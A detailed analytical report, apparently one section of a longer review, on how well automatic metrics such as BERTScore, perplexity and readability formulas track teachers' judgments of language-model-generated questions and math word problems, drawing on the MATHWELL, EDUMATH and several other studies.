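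In a made-up example, if "some" had a similarity of 0.7 to its closest match and every other word matched perfectly, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.98. Real scores would be slightly different, because changing one word also shifts the embeddings of the words around it.

Leaving out the second sentence is a more obvious fault, but it doesn't lower the score much more. Every remaining word has a perfect match in the reference, so precision is 1. Of the six missing words, "she" and "apples" occur elsewhere in the problem, so they still have matches. If the other four each have a similarity of 0.6 to their closest match, recall is 0.91 and F1 is 0.95.

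Suppose another generator writes "Sam takes 5 of Maria's dozen apples. What number remain?" The phrasing is a little stiff, but a child who knows what a dozen is can solve it. If its tokens and those of the reference match at 0.9 on average, its F1 is 0.90, below both of the unsolvable versions, so a teacher who kept the highest-scoring problem would keep one that can't be solved.

Real generators make similar mistakes. Fu and colleagues include the generated question "Who was a Taoist text inscribed with the name of gedei's wife?", for which the reference is "Who was Ögedei's wife?" The generated question contains almost every word of the reference, so recall should be high, and only the extra words would lower the score. Raters gave the question the lowest possible mark for answerability.

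A good question can score low if it asks about something different from the reference question. For a passage on photosynthesis, the reference might be "What gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?" A teacher could just as well ask "Where in the cell does photosynthesis happen?", but this has much less in common with the reference. "What gas do plants give off during photosynthesis?" is also a good question and is worded almost identically to the reference, but its answer is oxygen, so it would not match an answer sheet that expects carbon dioxide.

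### Tests on generated questions

Fu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for 3,000 questions based on 200 passages from SQuAD and HotpotQA. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from two passages. The table shows item-level Pearson correlations for BERTScore and two scores based on shared words, ROUGE-L and a version of BLEU. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

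| Criterion | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Clarity | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Conciseness | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the passage | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Consistency with the passage | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Answerability | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Match with the intended answer | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

BERTScore correlates more strongly with the ratings than BLEU does on every criterion, and it has the highest correlation of all ten reference-based scores on four of the seven. But its advantages are small, and all ten scores are weak measures. Its highest correlation is 0.31, for conciseness, probably because unnecessary words have no close match in a short reference and so lower precision. BERTScore still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the conciseness ratings, and for less than 2% of the variation in the answerability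 ratings.

In an approach that doesn't depend on ratings, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to write new questions for the same passages and answers as the existing reference questions. If BERTScore measured quality, these new questions should score at least as high as those by a language model. These writers then wrote another question after seeing a list of words that the original writer had taken from the passage. The study covered 748 examples from SQuAD, 96 from HotpotQA and 43 from TED-Ed, an educational video site. For HotpotQA, people also rated some of the questions on a scale from 0 to 6.

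| Source of the questions | BERTScore, SQuAD | BERTScore, HotpotQA | BERTScore, TED-Ed | Human rating, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 5.45 |
| People who had seen the original writer's words | 93.9 | 93.1 | 92.1 | – |
| BART-base, a small model trained on each collection | 92.1 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 2.80 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples in the prompt | 92.2 | 87.7 | 88.6 | – |
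| GPT-3.5, without examples | – | 87.5 | – | 4.60 |

On SQuAD, the new human questions score lower than both models' questions. Unlike the people, the models had seen questions from the collection and could pick up its style. But on HotpotQA and TED-Ed, the human questions score higher than the models' questions. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe the TED-Ed results as more evidence of the same failure. TED-Ed is the only educational material in the study, and 43 questions are too few to be conclusive.

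The effect of the word lists is more consistent. Showing people the original writer's words raised their scores by 2.3 to 3.5 points on all three collections, but BART-base and GPT-3.5 differ by less than 0.1 points on SQuAD. A difference between two generators could therefore easily come from how often they use the same words as the reference.

In the HotpotQA results, BERTScore also clearly ranks two systems in the wrong order. BART-base scores slightly higher than GPT-3.5 without examples, but people rated its outputs far lower, and many of them weren't questions. One reference question asked about a talent competition that one of a song's writers had won. BART-base produced the statement that "I Will Not Say Goodbye" is a song written by Chuck Cannon and Vicky. This statement scored 54, while a sensible human-written question about the competition scored 49.

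Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this fault deliberately. They had GPT-3.5 write statements that used as many of the original writer's words as possible, and compared them with three kinds of real question: the new human questions, simpler questions that required only one of the two passages, and unrelated questions from elsewhere in HotpotQA. The statements got the highest average BERTScore of the four groups, and also the highest average on BLEU, ROUGE-L and the two other reference-based scores in the test. The unrelated questions got by far the lowest BERTScores, so the measure can at least detect a question that belongs to a different passage.

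A current language model is unlikely to write a statement when asked for a question, so this fault matters less than it did for BART-base. The simpler questions are more relevant today. They were clear and answerable but didn't require the reasoning that HotpotQA is meant to test, and a high score for shared wording can't show whether a question requires that reasoning.

BERTScore still did better than the older scores in this study. Its correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.25 for BLEU and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. The human raters correlated with each other at 0.67, so 0.38 is better than it looks. BERTScore's correlation was 0.52 for complexity, which here meant whether a reader needs both passages, but only 0.27 for answerability and 0.18 for naturalness. The rated questions included the references, which match themselves perfectly. If the correlations include the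 references, they probably make BERTScore look better than it is.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at 20 pairs of questions on which BERTScore disagreed with their own measure, which has a language model try to answer each question. People agreed with BERTScore on eight of the pairs. Twenty pairs are too few to show that either measure is better, but the result suggests that BERTScore measures something people care about.

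More references can help a little. When Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each reference in nine ways and kept the highest score, the correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The paraphrases can raise the score of a question that asks for the same thing in other words. But they are all about the same fact, so a good question about a different part of the passage would probably gain very little.

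## How well do the scores agree with teachers' verdicts on generated questions?

The tests by Fu, Nguyen and their colleagues used questions about a given passage. For word problems written from scratch, the best evidence comes from the MATHWELL and EDUMATH studies. Both report the perplexity, BERTScore and reading level of problems from several generators, along with each generator's pass rate, which is the share of its problems that met all of the study's criteria.

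### Two sets of verdicts

For the MATHWELL study, Christ and colleagues collected 250 problems from each of six generators. For each problem, they gave the generator eight teacher-approved examples and asked for a new problem on a topic that children like. An annotator with teaching experience judged all 1,500 problems without knowing which generator had written each one. A problem passed if it was solvable, accurate and appropriate.

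| Generator | Perplexity (Llama-2 70B) | Perplexity (GPT-2) | BERTScore to GSM8K | Average length in tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.50 | 10.68 | 84.6 | 66.0 | 78.8% |
| MATHWELL | 2.44 | 9.90 | 84.2 | 54.7 | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.64 | 10.57 | 84.6 | 52.8 | 62.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.52 | 9.97 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 62.4% |
| MAmmoTH | 2.76 | 11.96 | 84.6 | 45.9 | 56.8% |
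| LLEMMA | 3.82 | 15.20 | 84.0 | 56.4 | 15.2% |

For the EDUMATH study, Christ and colleagues tested nine newer generators, with 250 problems from each of three OpenAI models and 1,000 from each of the others. The prompts again had eight examples, but each problem also had to fit a particular Virginia mathematics standard for grades 3 to 5. This time an LLM judge, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, gave the verdicts, using the instructions the team had written for teachers.

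| Generator | Perplexity (GPT-2) | BERTScore to ASDIV | Average question length in tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUMATH 30B | 12.0 | 73.8 | 60.4 | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 74.2 | 63.5 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.3 | 74.3 | 64.5 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 15.7 | 74.1 | 61.8 | 92.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 12.5 | 74.1 | 66.5 | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 12.3 | 74.0 | 68.1 | 87.3% |
| EDUMATH 12B | 9.5 | 73.8 | 54.9 | 85.9% |
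| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 | 63.9% |

The researchers built two of these generators. EDUMATH 12B is Gemma 3 12B, trained further on approved problems. EDUMATH 30B is Qwen 3 30B with no further training. In both, a small classifier discards problems it predicts will fail.

The pass rates of the two EDUMATH generators may be too high. In preparing the training labels, the team counted a teacher-approved problem as a failure if Gemma 3 27B rejected it. The generators were therefore trained on, or filtered by, the verdicts of the model that later judged them. The seven other generators had no such advantage, so it makes sense to look at them separately as well. Gemma 3 27B also judged its own problems, but it failed about a quarter of them, so any bias toward its own problems seems small.

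### Perplexity and pass rates across generators

The rank correlations in the next table were calculated for this report from the averages published in the two papers. A negative correlation means that generators with lower perplexity had higher pass rates, which is the relationship assumed in both papers.

| Generators compared | Scoring model | Rank correlation of perplexity with pass rate |
|---|---|---|
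| MATHWELL study, all six | Llama-2 70B | −0.89 |
| MATHWELL study, all six | GPT-2 | −0.60 |
| MATHWELL study, without LLEMMA | Llama-2 70B | −0.80 |
| MATHWELL study, without LLEMMA | GPT-2 | −0.30 |
| EDUMATH study, all nine | GPT-2 | +0.58 |
| EDUMATH study, the seven outside generators | GPT-2 | +0.99 |

The first result looks good for perplexity, which under Llama-2 puts only two pairs of neighbouring generators in the wrong order: GPT-4 Turbo and MATHWELL, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. Samples of 250 are too small to reliably separate the pass rates within either pair. A random ordering of the six generators would produce a correlation at least this strong in this direction about once in 60 tries.

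Perplexity is less useful for choosing between generators, though. Problems from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 have nearly the same perplexity (2.50 and 2.52), but their pass rates differ by 16 percentage points. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, Llama-2's problems even have lower perplexity than GPT-4 Turbo's.

In the EDUMATH study, the relationship reverses. Gemma 3 12B has the lowest pass rate and the second-lowest perplexity, while the three OpenAI models have the highest perplexities and pass rates of 92% or more. A district that chose the model with the lowest perplexity would pick EDUMATH 12B, which ranks seventh of nine by pass rate. If it considered only models not trained for the task, it would pick Gemma 3 12B.

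### Why the direction changes

Both studies compare too few generators to establish a general rule in either direction. The +0.99 correlation looks very unlikely to be due to chance, but the seven generators come from only three families. Perplexity and pass rate are both lowest for Gemma's problems, higher for Qwen's and highest for OpenAI's. Three families would have matching orders by chance one time in six. A single generator can also change the result greatly. Adding EDUMATH 12B to the seven lowers the correlation only to 0.92, but adding EDUMATH 30B as well lowers it to 0.58.

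The choice of scoring model affects the strength of the correlation, but it doesn't explain why the sign differs between the two studies. GPT-2 scored the problems in both, and its correlations were −0.60 in one and +0.58 in the other.

Question length probably explains part of why the two studies differ on perplexity, since longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. Among the seven outside generators in the EDUMATH study, those that write longer problems tend to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.86) and lower pass rates (−0.88). In the MATHWELL study, if LLEMMA is left out, generators that write longer problems always have higher pass rates. The studies therefore differ on length as they do on perplexity. However, the link between length and perplexity in the MATHWELL study is strong under Llama-2 (−0.80 without LLEMMA) but weak under GPT-2 (−0.30), so length can't be the whole explanation.

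Longer problems may be more likely to fail in the EDUMATH study because they have more room for a step that the standard doesn't cover, like the division in the book-fair problem. Of the Gemma 3 12B problems that failed on standards alignment, 30% required mathematics outside the standard. The MATHWELL study didn't judge problems against a standard, and its longest problems came from GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the group.

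Further training can lower perplexity and raise the pass rate at the same time. Training Gemma 3 12B further to make EDUMATH 12B lowered average perplexity from 11.3 to 9.5 and raised the pass rate from 64% to 86%. Perplexity fell even though the problems became a third shorter, which should have raised it. MATHWELL, a further-trained Llama-2, also has lower perplexity and a higher pass rate than the original. These two pairs don't show that predictable problems are better, because training on a uniform set of bad problems would presumably lower perplexity too.

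Agreement also depends on the kind of failure. In the MATHWELL study, more than half of LLEMMA's problems were unsolvable. One, for example, gave the numbers of ground-type and water-type Pokémon and then contradicted them. Such failures were rare in the later EDUMATH study. For each of its nine generators, at least 90% of the failures were in the accuracy of the solution or the fit to the standard. A score computed on the question can't detect an error in the solution, and it doesn't take the standard into account.

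### BERTScore and readability across generators

In the MATHWELL study, BERTScore similarity to GSM8K hardly varies between generators, ranging from 84.0 to 84.6, while pass rates range from 15% to 79%. Three generators tie at 84.6, with pass rates of 57%, 63% and 79%. The rank correlation between BERTScore and pass rate is 0.39, mostly because LLEMMA is last on both.

In the EDUMATH study, the similarity of the models' problems to the human-written ASDIV problems ranges from 73.8 to 74.5, while their pass rates range from 64% to 95%. The rank correlation between similarity and pass rate is 0.03. Gemma 3 27B's problems are the most similar to ASDIV but have the second-lowest pass rate, while EDUMATH 30B's have the highest pass rate and tie for the least similar.

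The prompts may have narrowed the range of scores, because they gave every generator in a study examples from the same approved collection. The averages also include comparisons with many human-written problems, most of them on other topics. A difference of half a point could still be statistically reliable in samples this large, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a generator.

Reading level doesn't separate the generators well either. The MATHWELL generator had the lowest average Flesch-Kincaid grade in its study and was the only one with no problems above grade 8, the study's limit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some problems above grade 8, but its pass rate was at least as high as MATHWELL's. The annotator judged each problem as a whole and evidently accepted most of GPT-4 Turbo's.

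The EDUMATH study combines eight readability formulas into a score from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The nine generators' average scores lie between 0.371 and 0.392. Individual problems vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 in the collections the team examined. The two generators with the lowest pass rates, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, write the most readable questions by this measure. Across all nine, generators with harder-to-read questions have slightly higher pass rates, but the rank correlation of 0.24 is too weak to mean much.

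### Passing and failing problems from the same generator

Comparisons between generators can't help a teacher who already has one decide which of its problems to keep. In the MATHWELL study, Christ and colleagues also compare the average perplexity of each generator's passing problems with the average for all of its problems. They find no significant difference, except for LLEMMA.

This comparison makes any difference look smaller than it is, because the passing problems are also part of the full set. The average for the failing problems can be worked out from the published figures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 62.8% of the problems passed, with an average perplexity of 2.70, and the average for all of them was 2.64. The failing average *x* must therefore satisfy

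$$0.628 \times 2.70 + 0.372\,x = 2.64$$

which gives *x* = 2.54. The same calculation for the other generators gives the last column of the table. Rounding in the published figures could shift these values by up to about 0.04.

| Generator | Perplexity of passing problems | Perplexity of failing problems (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| MATHWELL | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.70 | 2.54 |
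| Llama-2 70B | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| MAmmoTH | 2.74 | 2.79 |
| LLEMMA | 3.14 | 3.94 |

For four of the six generators, passing and failing problems differ by no more than 0.05. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failing problems are more predictable than its passing ones, probably because they are longer (about 58 tokens versus 50).

These gaps are small compared with the variation between individual problems. The published standard errors imply that perplexities within MATHWELL's set have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, a random passing problem has lower perplexity than a random failing one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure is about 40%, so a teacher would do slightly better by keeping the problem with the higher perplexity.

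Perplexity helps only with LLEMMA's problems, and even then it picks the better of two problems only about 64% of the time. LLEMMA's passing problems also tend to have lower reading grades than its problems as a whole. LLEMMA often writes confused text, which these scores can detect. But a perplexity cut-off that worked for LLEMMA wouldn't suit the other generators, because its passing problems average 3.14, higher than the average for any other generator's failing problems. A limit of 2.9 would tend to reject LLEMMA's good problems and accept the other generators' bad ones.

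The other scores don't separate passing from failing problems either. For every generator except LLEMMA, the distribution of Flesch-Kincaid grades is about the same for passing problems as for all problems. Within-set BERTScore is 0.1 to 0.4 points higher among the passing problems for the five stronger generators, and 1 point higher for LLEMMA. Removing the failing problems apparently leaves a slightly more uniform set, perhaps because some of the failing ones were odd.

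The EDUMATH study doesn't break its scores down in this way, but EDUMATH 30B and Qwen 3 30B can be compared because they are the same model with and without the filter. Filtering cut the share of failing problems by more than half, from 12.7% to 5.4% according to the judge, while all three scores stayed nearly the same. Average perplexity fell from 12.3 to 12.0, the readability composite from 0.383 to 0.380, and similarity to ASDIV from 74.0 to 73.8. The clearest change was in length, which fell from 68 to 60 tokens per question.

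### The claim that the scores show quality

Christ and colleagues interpret the scores more favourably in both papers. The MATHWELL paper states that "Lower PPL [perplexity] implies better outputs". The EDUMATH paper notes that EDUMATH 12B has the lowest perplexity of all and that EDUMATH 30B has the lowest among the larger models, "suggesting their MWPs [math word problems] are high quality".

EDUMATH 30B's perplexity is poor evidence that its problems are the best, though they may well be. Gemma 3 27B's average perplexity is only 0.2 higher, a gap that could easily be chance, but its pass rate is 19 points lower. The OpenAI models' perplexities are about four points higher than EDUMATH 30B's, but their pass rates are within three points of its rate.

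The paper also argues that the human criteria must be good at identifying high-quality problems, because its generators do well on both the automatic scores and the pass rate. Both measures do look favourable for the two EDUMATH generators, but for the other seven, low perplexity goes with a low pass rate. Judging the criteria by their agreement with perplexity would therefore count against them.

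Human-written problems are even stronger evidence against the claim that lower perplexity means better problems. GSM8K's average perplexity under Llama-2 is 4.05, higher than that of any generator in the MATHWELL study, including LLEMMA, which had a perplexity of 3.82 and a pass rate of 15%. Some GSM8K problems are unsuitable for children, but it is hard to believe that they are worse overall than LLEMMA's, more than half of which were unsolvable.

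BERTScore supports the narrower claim that the generated problems resemble existing ones in wording and subject. LLEMMA's problems score 84.0 against GSM8K's, close to the 84.5 that GSM8K's problems score against one another, even though most of LLEMMA's problems are unusable.

### How far teachers agree with one another

In the MATHWELL study, other annotators also judged some of the 1,500 problems. In the EDUMATH study, Christ and colleagues had two teachers judge each of the 3,012 problems collected for training. The table shows how often the annotators agreed.

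| Criterion | MATHWELL study | EDUMATH study |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Accurate | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Appropriate | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| Fits the standard | – | 75.3% |
| Meets all criteria | 78.3% | 65.5% |

Teachers in the EDUMATH study found it harder to agree on accuracy because they also had to decide whether a child could follow the solution. The overall verdict combines all the criteria, so a disagreement about any one criterion can change it.

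These percentages include agreement by chance. If the two EDUMATH teachers each passed between half and two thirds of the problems, they would agree 50 to 56% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.2 to 0.3. A similar estimate for the MATHWELL annotators gives a kappa of about 0.5. LLEMMA produced many obviously bad problems, which probably explains part of this higher agreement.

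Much of the disagreement between annotators in the MATHWELL study arose because the main annotator was stricter than the others. In about 80% of the disagreements, the main annotator rejected something that another annotator accepted. If that proportion holds for the overall verdict, the other annotators' pass rate would have been roughly 13 percentage points higher than the main annotator's. Christ and colleagues report that their results didn't change when they switched the disputed labels.

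A former teacher on the team and an undergraduate education student checked the EDUMATH judge, and their kappa with each other was only 0.34. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.30, which is reassuringly close to their agreement with each other, but that is a modest standard. They checked only 100 problems in total, too few to show whether the judge was equally strict with every generator.

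Disagreement between raters limits how well an automatic score can correlate with their verdicts. If two raters judge the same underlying quality with independent errors, and their verdicts correlate at *r*, measurement theory shows that a perfect measure of that quality would correlate at √*r* with either rater's verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts with similar pass rates, kappa is close to the correlation, so a kappa of 0.34 puts the ceiling at about 0.58. A correlation of 0.4 on single problems would therefore be a good result for an automatic score.

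However, disagreement between raters doesn't explain the three scores' weak results. Random rating errors largely cancel out in averages over 250 or 1,000 problems, so they can't explain why Gemma 3 12B combines low perplexity with a low pass rate. On single problems, they would shrink a real difference between passing and failing problems but not erase it. The same verdicts were consistent enough to show large differences between generators.

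### Evidence from other kinds of question

The scores do agree with experts in one other study, at least at first sight. Jaldi and colleagues computed theirs on the 2,550 data-science questions that Scaria and colleagues' experts had already graded, which came from five older models. Averaging the experts' verdicts over the five prompts gives this comparison:

| Generator | Rated high quality by experts | BERTScore consistency across Bloom levels | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
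|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.8% | 86% | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 78% | 16 |
| Mistral | 72.6% | 68% | 14 |
| PaLM 2 | 71.8% | 61% | 14 |
| Llama-2 | 70.4% | 45% | 13 |

The BERTScore measure ranks the five generators in the same order as the experts do. This is partly luck, because the experts' ratings of the last three are within about two points of one another. With the simplest prompt alone, the rank correlation is only 0.2. The measure compares a generator's questions on one topic with each other, so it doesn't test similarity to human questions. It may still reflect something useful, such as whether a model stays on topic.

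In this study, higher reading grades went with better ratings, if anything. Four of the five prompts asked for questions suited to graduate students, and these nearly always produced higher reading grades than the simplest prompt. With three of the four, the experts also approved a larger share of every model's questions. With the most detailed prompt, however, they approved a smaller share of Llama-2's questions (49%, against 74% for the simplest prompt) and Mistral's (67%, against 71%). Long words and sentences are not much of a problem for graduate students, so treating a lower reading grade as better would mostly have favoured the questions that experts liked less.

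*Harnessing the Power of Prompt-based Techniques for Generating School-Level Questions* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2023) compared six models on Indian textbook passages about history, geography, economics, environmental studies and science. Two high school teachers and three students each rated 1,800 questions from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for three of the models when the prompt included a phrase indicating the passage's main theme.

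| Generator | BERTScore to the reference question | Grammar | Appropriateness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on the collection | 0.818 | 4.14 | 4.02 | 3.93 |
| BART, trained on the collection | 0.809 | 3.97 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Text-Davinci-003, not trained on it | 0.803 | 4.91 | 4.70 | 4.26 |

BERTScore ranks T5 first, but the raters preferred Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on every criterion. Across all six models, the rank correlation between BERTScore and the ratings is 0.49 for relevance and −0.03 for appropriateness. T5 had been trained on questions from the same collection as the references, so it could pick up their style. In one example, it asked how purchasing power parity helps in economics, then told the reader to "Read more" and repeated the question. Agreement among the raters was moderate at best, with kappas from 0.32 for novelty to 0.49 for grammar, but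 the 0.77-point gap in grammar ratings is too large for their disagreement to explain.

The ranking also changes in *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (Amini, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025). They generated multiple-choice questions that test whether children in grades 3 to 5 understand prefixes, suffixes and roots. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, further trained on 268 existing items, and the much larger GPT-3.5 without further training.

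They converted each question's perplexity under GPT-2 into a fluency score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{fluency} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL} - 20}{k}\right)$$

Here *k* is a constant, and results below 0 count as 0 while results above 100 count as 100. If *k* were 100, a perplexity of 50 would give a fluency of 70, and a perplexity of 120 or more would give 0. A perplexity of 20 or less gives a fluency of 100 whatever *k* is. All 15 generators in the MATHWELL and EDUMATH studies have average perplexities below 20 under GPT-2, so their averages would all become 100 on this scale.

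In the study by Amini and colleagues, fluency averaged only about 32 for Gemma and 36 for GPT-3.5, although both models scored above 90 for grammar. The question format probably explains the low fluency scores. The stems of the existing items are about nine words long, and a list of answer options is hard to predict even when it is well written.

Experts rated a sample of the questions on five yes-or-no criteria, including clear instructions, a correct answer and suitable wrong options. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, then rated all the questions, using the experts' ratings as examples. GPT-3.5 scored better than Gemma on both fluency and Flesch Reading Ease with all six prompts the researchers compared. But Gemma scored higher on the expert-based ratings with all six, averaging 3.90 out of 5 compared with 3.34 for GPT-3.5. The largest gap was in the accuracy of the answer, where Gemma averaged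 0.89 and GPT-3.5 0.70.

Fluency was no better a guide to choosing a prompt for Gemma. Asking the model to reason step by step gave its highest fluency score, 36.3, and its lowest rating, 3.58. The two measures agreed better for GPT-3.5, where including examples in the prompt gave the highest fluency and one of the higher ratings. The ratings come mostly from GPT-4.1, so they are less reliable than a full set of expert judgments. But one of GPT-3.5's questions illustrates the experts' concern. It asks which word uses the prefix "mis-" to show "doing something the wrong way". The intended answer is "misuse", but "misconduct" is also an option, and a strong student could reasonably choose it.

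## Does similarity to existing questions show suitability, and can the scores detect novelty?

In the MATHWELL study, Christ and colleagues use similarity to GSM8K as evidence that their generated problems suit a classroom. Their teacher-approved set has a BERTScore of 84.3 against GSM8K, and GSM8K's problems score 84.5 against one another. GSM8K was written by people, so Christ and colleagues infer from these scores and from low perplexity that the generated problems are close to human quality and "will likely be similar to ones students normally encounter".

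The two BERTScores are close, so by this measure a generated problem is about as similar to a random GSM8K problem as another GSM8K problem is. Whether that makes it suitable for teaching depends on what GSM8K contains.

### Where GSM8K came from

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI created GSM8K to train and test language models. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve because OpenAI wanted to challenge the models of the time. Freelancers on Upwork wrote the first thousand problems, and workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote most of the rest. Christ and colleagues themselves call such collections "crowd-sourced and not intentionally educational".

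An early language model may have written some of this "human" baseline. Cobbe and colleagues gave the writers sample questions generated by GPT-3, which they could use unchanged, adapt or ignore, and the paper doesn't say how many went in unchanged.

To check quality, other workers solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a second round on a smaller sample, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreements. This is good evidence that nearly all the problems are solvable and have one answer, but it doesn't show whether they suit a particular grade or cover suitable topics.

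### Faults that similarity passes on

In one GSM8K problem, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of each day's pills cost $1.50 each, the other five each cost $5.50 more, and the student must find the total cost. The arithmetic is reasonable for middle school, but Christ and colleagues mark the problem as inappropriate for young learners because it mentions taking pills. Some teachers might accept it, since many children take medicine. Changing the pills to stickers would remove the objection but barely change the problem's similarity to the rest of GSM8K.

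Christ and colleagues also had Llama-2 70B imitate this collection, giving it eight random GSM8K examples for each new problem. Teachers judged 100 of the results. Barely half were appropriate, and only 35% met all the criteria. When they gave the model eight teacher-approved examples instead, 62% met them all. The gap is too large to be chance, though the second prompt also asked for a topic that children like, which may have helped.

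These figures don't show what share of GSM8K is unsuitable, because the teachers judged Llama-2's problems, not the originals. Llama-2 makes mistakes of its own, even with the better examples. GSM8K also contains good material. When the team trained the model on GSM8K and then prompted it with examples chosen in consultation with teachers, nearly 60% of its problems passed.

The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal, but BERTScore barely reflects it. The teacher-approved set is almost as similar to GSM8K as GSM8K is to itself, even though Christ and colleagues present it as more suitable for children. If they are right, similarity to GSM8K can't be what makes it more suitable. The problems that Llama-2 wrote from GSM8K examples would presumably score at least as high for similarity, yet nearly two thirds of them failed.

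### Closer to the textbook, but lower scores

*LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) measured similarity to a textbook rather than to a collection made for testing models. The study took place in a third-year university course on operating systems. The instructor wrote 32 multiple-choice questions, and ChatGPT wrote alternatives to 24 of them. The instructor accepted an alternative only if it was clear, had one correct answer and needed about the same effort as the original. Each student then received one version or the other at random.

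ChatGPT's questions were closer to the textbook than the instructor's were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21 compared with 0.14. (This measure compares embeddings of whole texts, so it isn't BERTScore.) But students averaged 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's.

Closeness to the textbook probably didn't cause the lower scores. Among questions with a similarity of 0.242 or less, students still had a higher error rate on ChatGPT's questions (30%) than on the instructor's (23%). Witsken and colleagues suggest that students were used to the instructor's style, or that they had relied on lecture notes instead of reading the textbook. Lower scores also don't mean that a question is worse, because it may just be harder.

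The study is small, with 23 of the course's 25 students included in the analysis. The significance test treats their 714 answers as independent, although each student gave about 30. The instructor's average also appears to include the eight questions without a ChatGPT version, and ChatGPT had repeatedly failed to produce an acceptable match for five of these. The safest conclusion is that questions can be closer to the textbook without being easier for students assigned to read it.

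### When a teacher wants familiar questions

A teacher may want similarity in a practice set. A child who has just learned to subtract needs several problems of the same kind, and unfamiliar wording can make the practice harder. A fair test should also resemble what the class has done, and the operating-systems students may have benefited from knowing their instructor's phrasing.

Christ and colleagues use similarity more defensibly elsewhere in their paper. They treat likeness to classroom problems as a baseline requirement for training data, along with good grammar, and then add requirements such as appropriate difficulty and content. Used this way, a very low similarity score could flag text that isn't a word problem, while a high score would only mean that the problem should be examined further.

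For this purpose, the comparison should be with questions the students have already seen, such as those on last month's worksheets. The teacher would still want to exclude exact repeats, because a student who remembers the answer gets little practice.

### What can be new about a question

A question can be new in several ways, some of which matter more than others. Each version in the table changes something different about the earlier apple problem: "Maria has 12 apples. She gives 5 apples to Sam. How many apples does she have left?"

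| What is new | Problem | Solution | Share of its words that occur in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Maya has 14 apples. She gives 6 apples to Ben. How many apples does she have left? | 14 − 6 = 8 | 76% |
| Wording | Maria starts with a dozen apples and hands 5 of them to Sam. What number does that leave her? | 12 − 5 = 7 | 32% |
| Setting | A bus is carrying 12 people. At the museum, 5 people get off. How many are still on board? | 12 − 5 = 7 | 21% |
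| Mathematical structure | Maria has some apples. She gives 5 apples to Sam. She has 12 apples left. How many apples did she have before? | 12 + 5 = 17 | 86% |
| Demand on the student | Maria has 12 apples. She gives 5 apples to Sam. Sam says she has 17 apples left. What mistake did he make? | He added instead of subtracting | 68% |

The version with a new structure shares the most words with the original, even more than the version that only changes names and numbers. But a child who has learned to subtract whenever someone gives something away will get the new structure wrong, answering 7 instead of 17. The bus problem shares the fewest words with the original but needs the same subtraction.

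BERTScore would narrow these differences, because it also counts related words, such as "dozen" and "12", as partial matches. But the version with a new structure would probably still score high, since nearly all its words appear in the original. A teacher who used a low BERTScore to find new problems would be more likely to pick the bus version than the one with a new structure.

A study of physics problems also shows that wording and structure can vary independently. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (Mittra, 2026) describes a system that links equations through a shared variable before a language model writes the story. Linking *F* = *ma* to *S* = *ut* + ½*at*² gave a problem in which a force of 30 N acts for 10 seconds on a 10 kg truck moving at 20 m/s. The student must find the acceleration (3 m/s²) and then the distance (350 m). A 10 kg truck is unrealistic,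 so a more complex structure evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible problem.

Mittra measured repetition with the average BLEU score between pairs of problems from the same generator. GPT-3.5 scored 0.029 and the new system 0.059, so GPT-3.5's wording was more varied. But when 50 engineering students rated the problems' difficulty from 0 to 2, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.48 and the new system 1.75. Mittra interprets a low BLEU score as a sign that a generator isn't reusing problem structures, but BLEU only counts shared words and phrases.

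BERTScore is only weakly related to people's ratings of novelty. In Maity and colleagues' study of Indian textbook passages, raters also judged how original each question was compared with the reference question. When the prompt included a theme phrase, the model with the highest BERTScore, T5, had the lowest novelty rating, 2.93 out of 5. Across all six models, though, the rank correlation between BERTScore and novelty was only −0.2.

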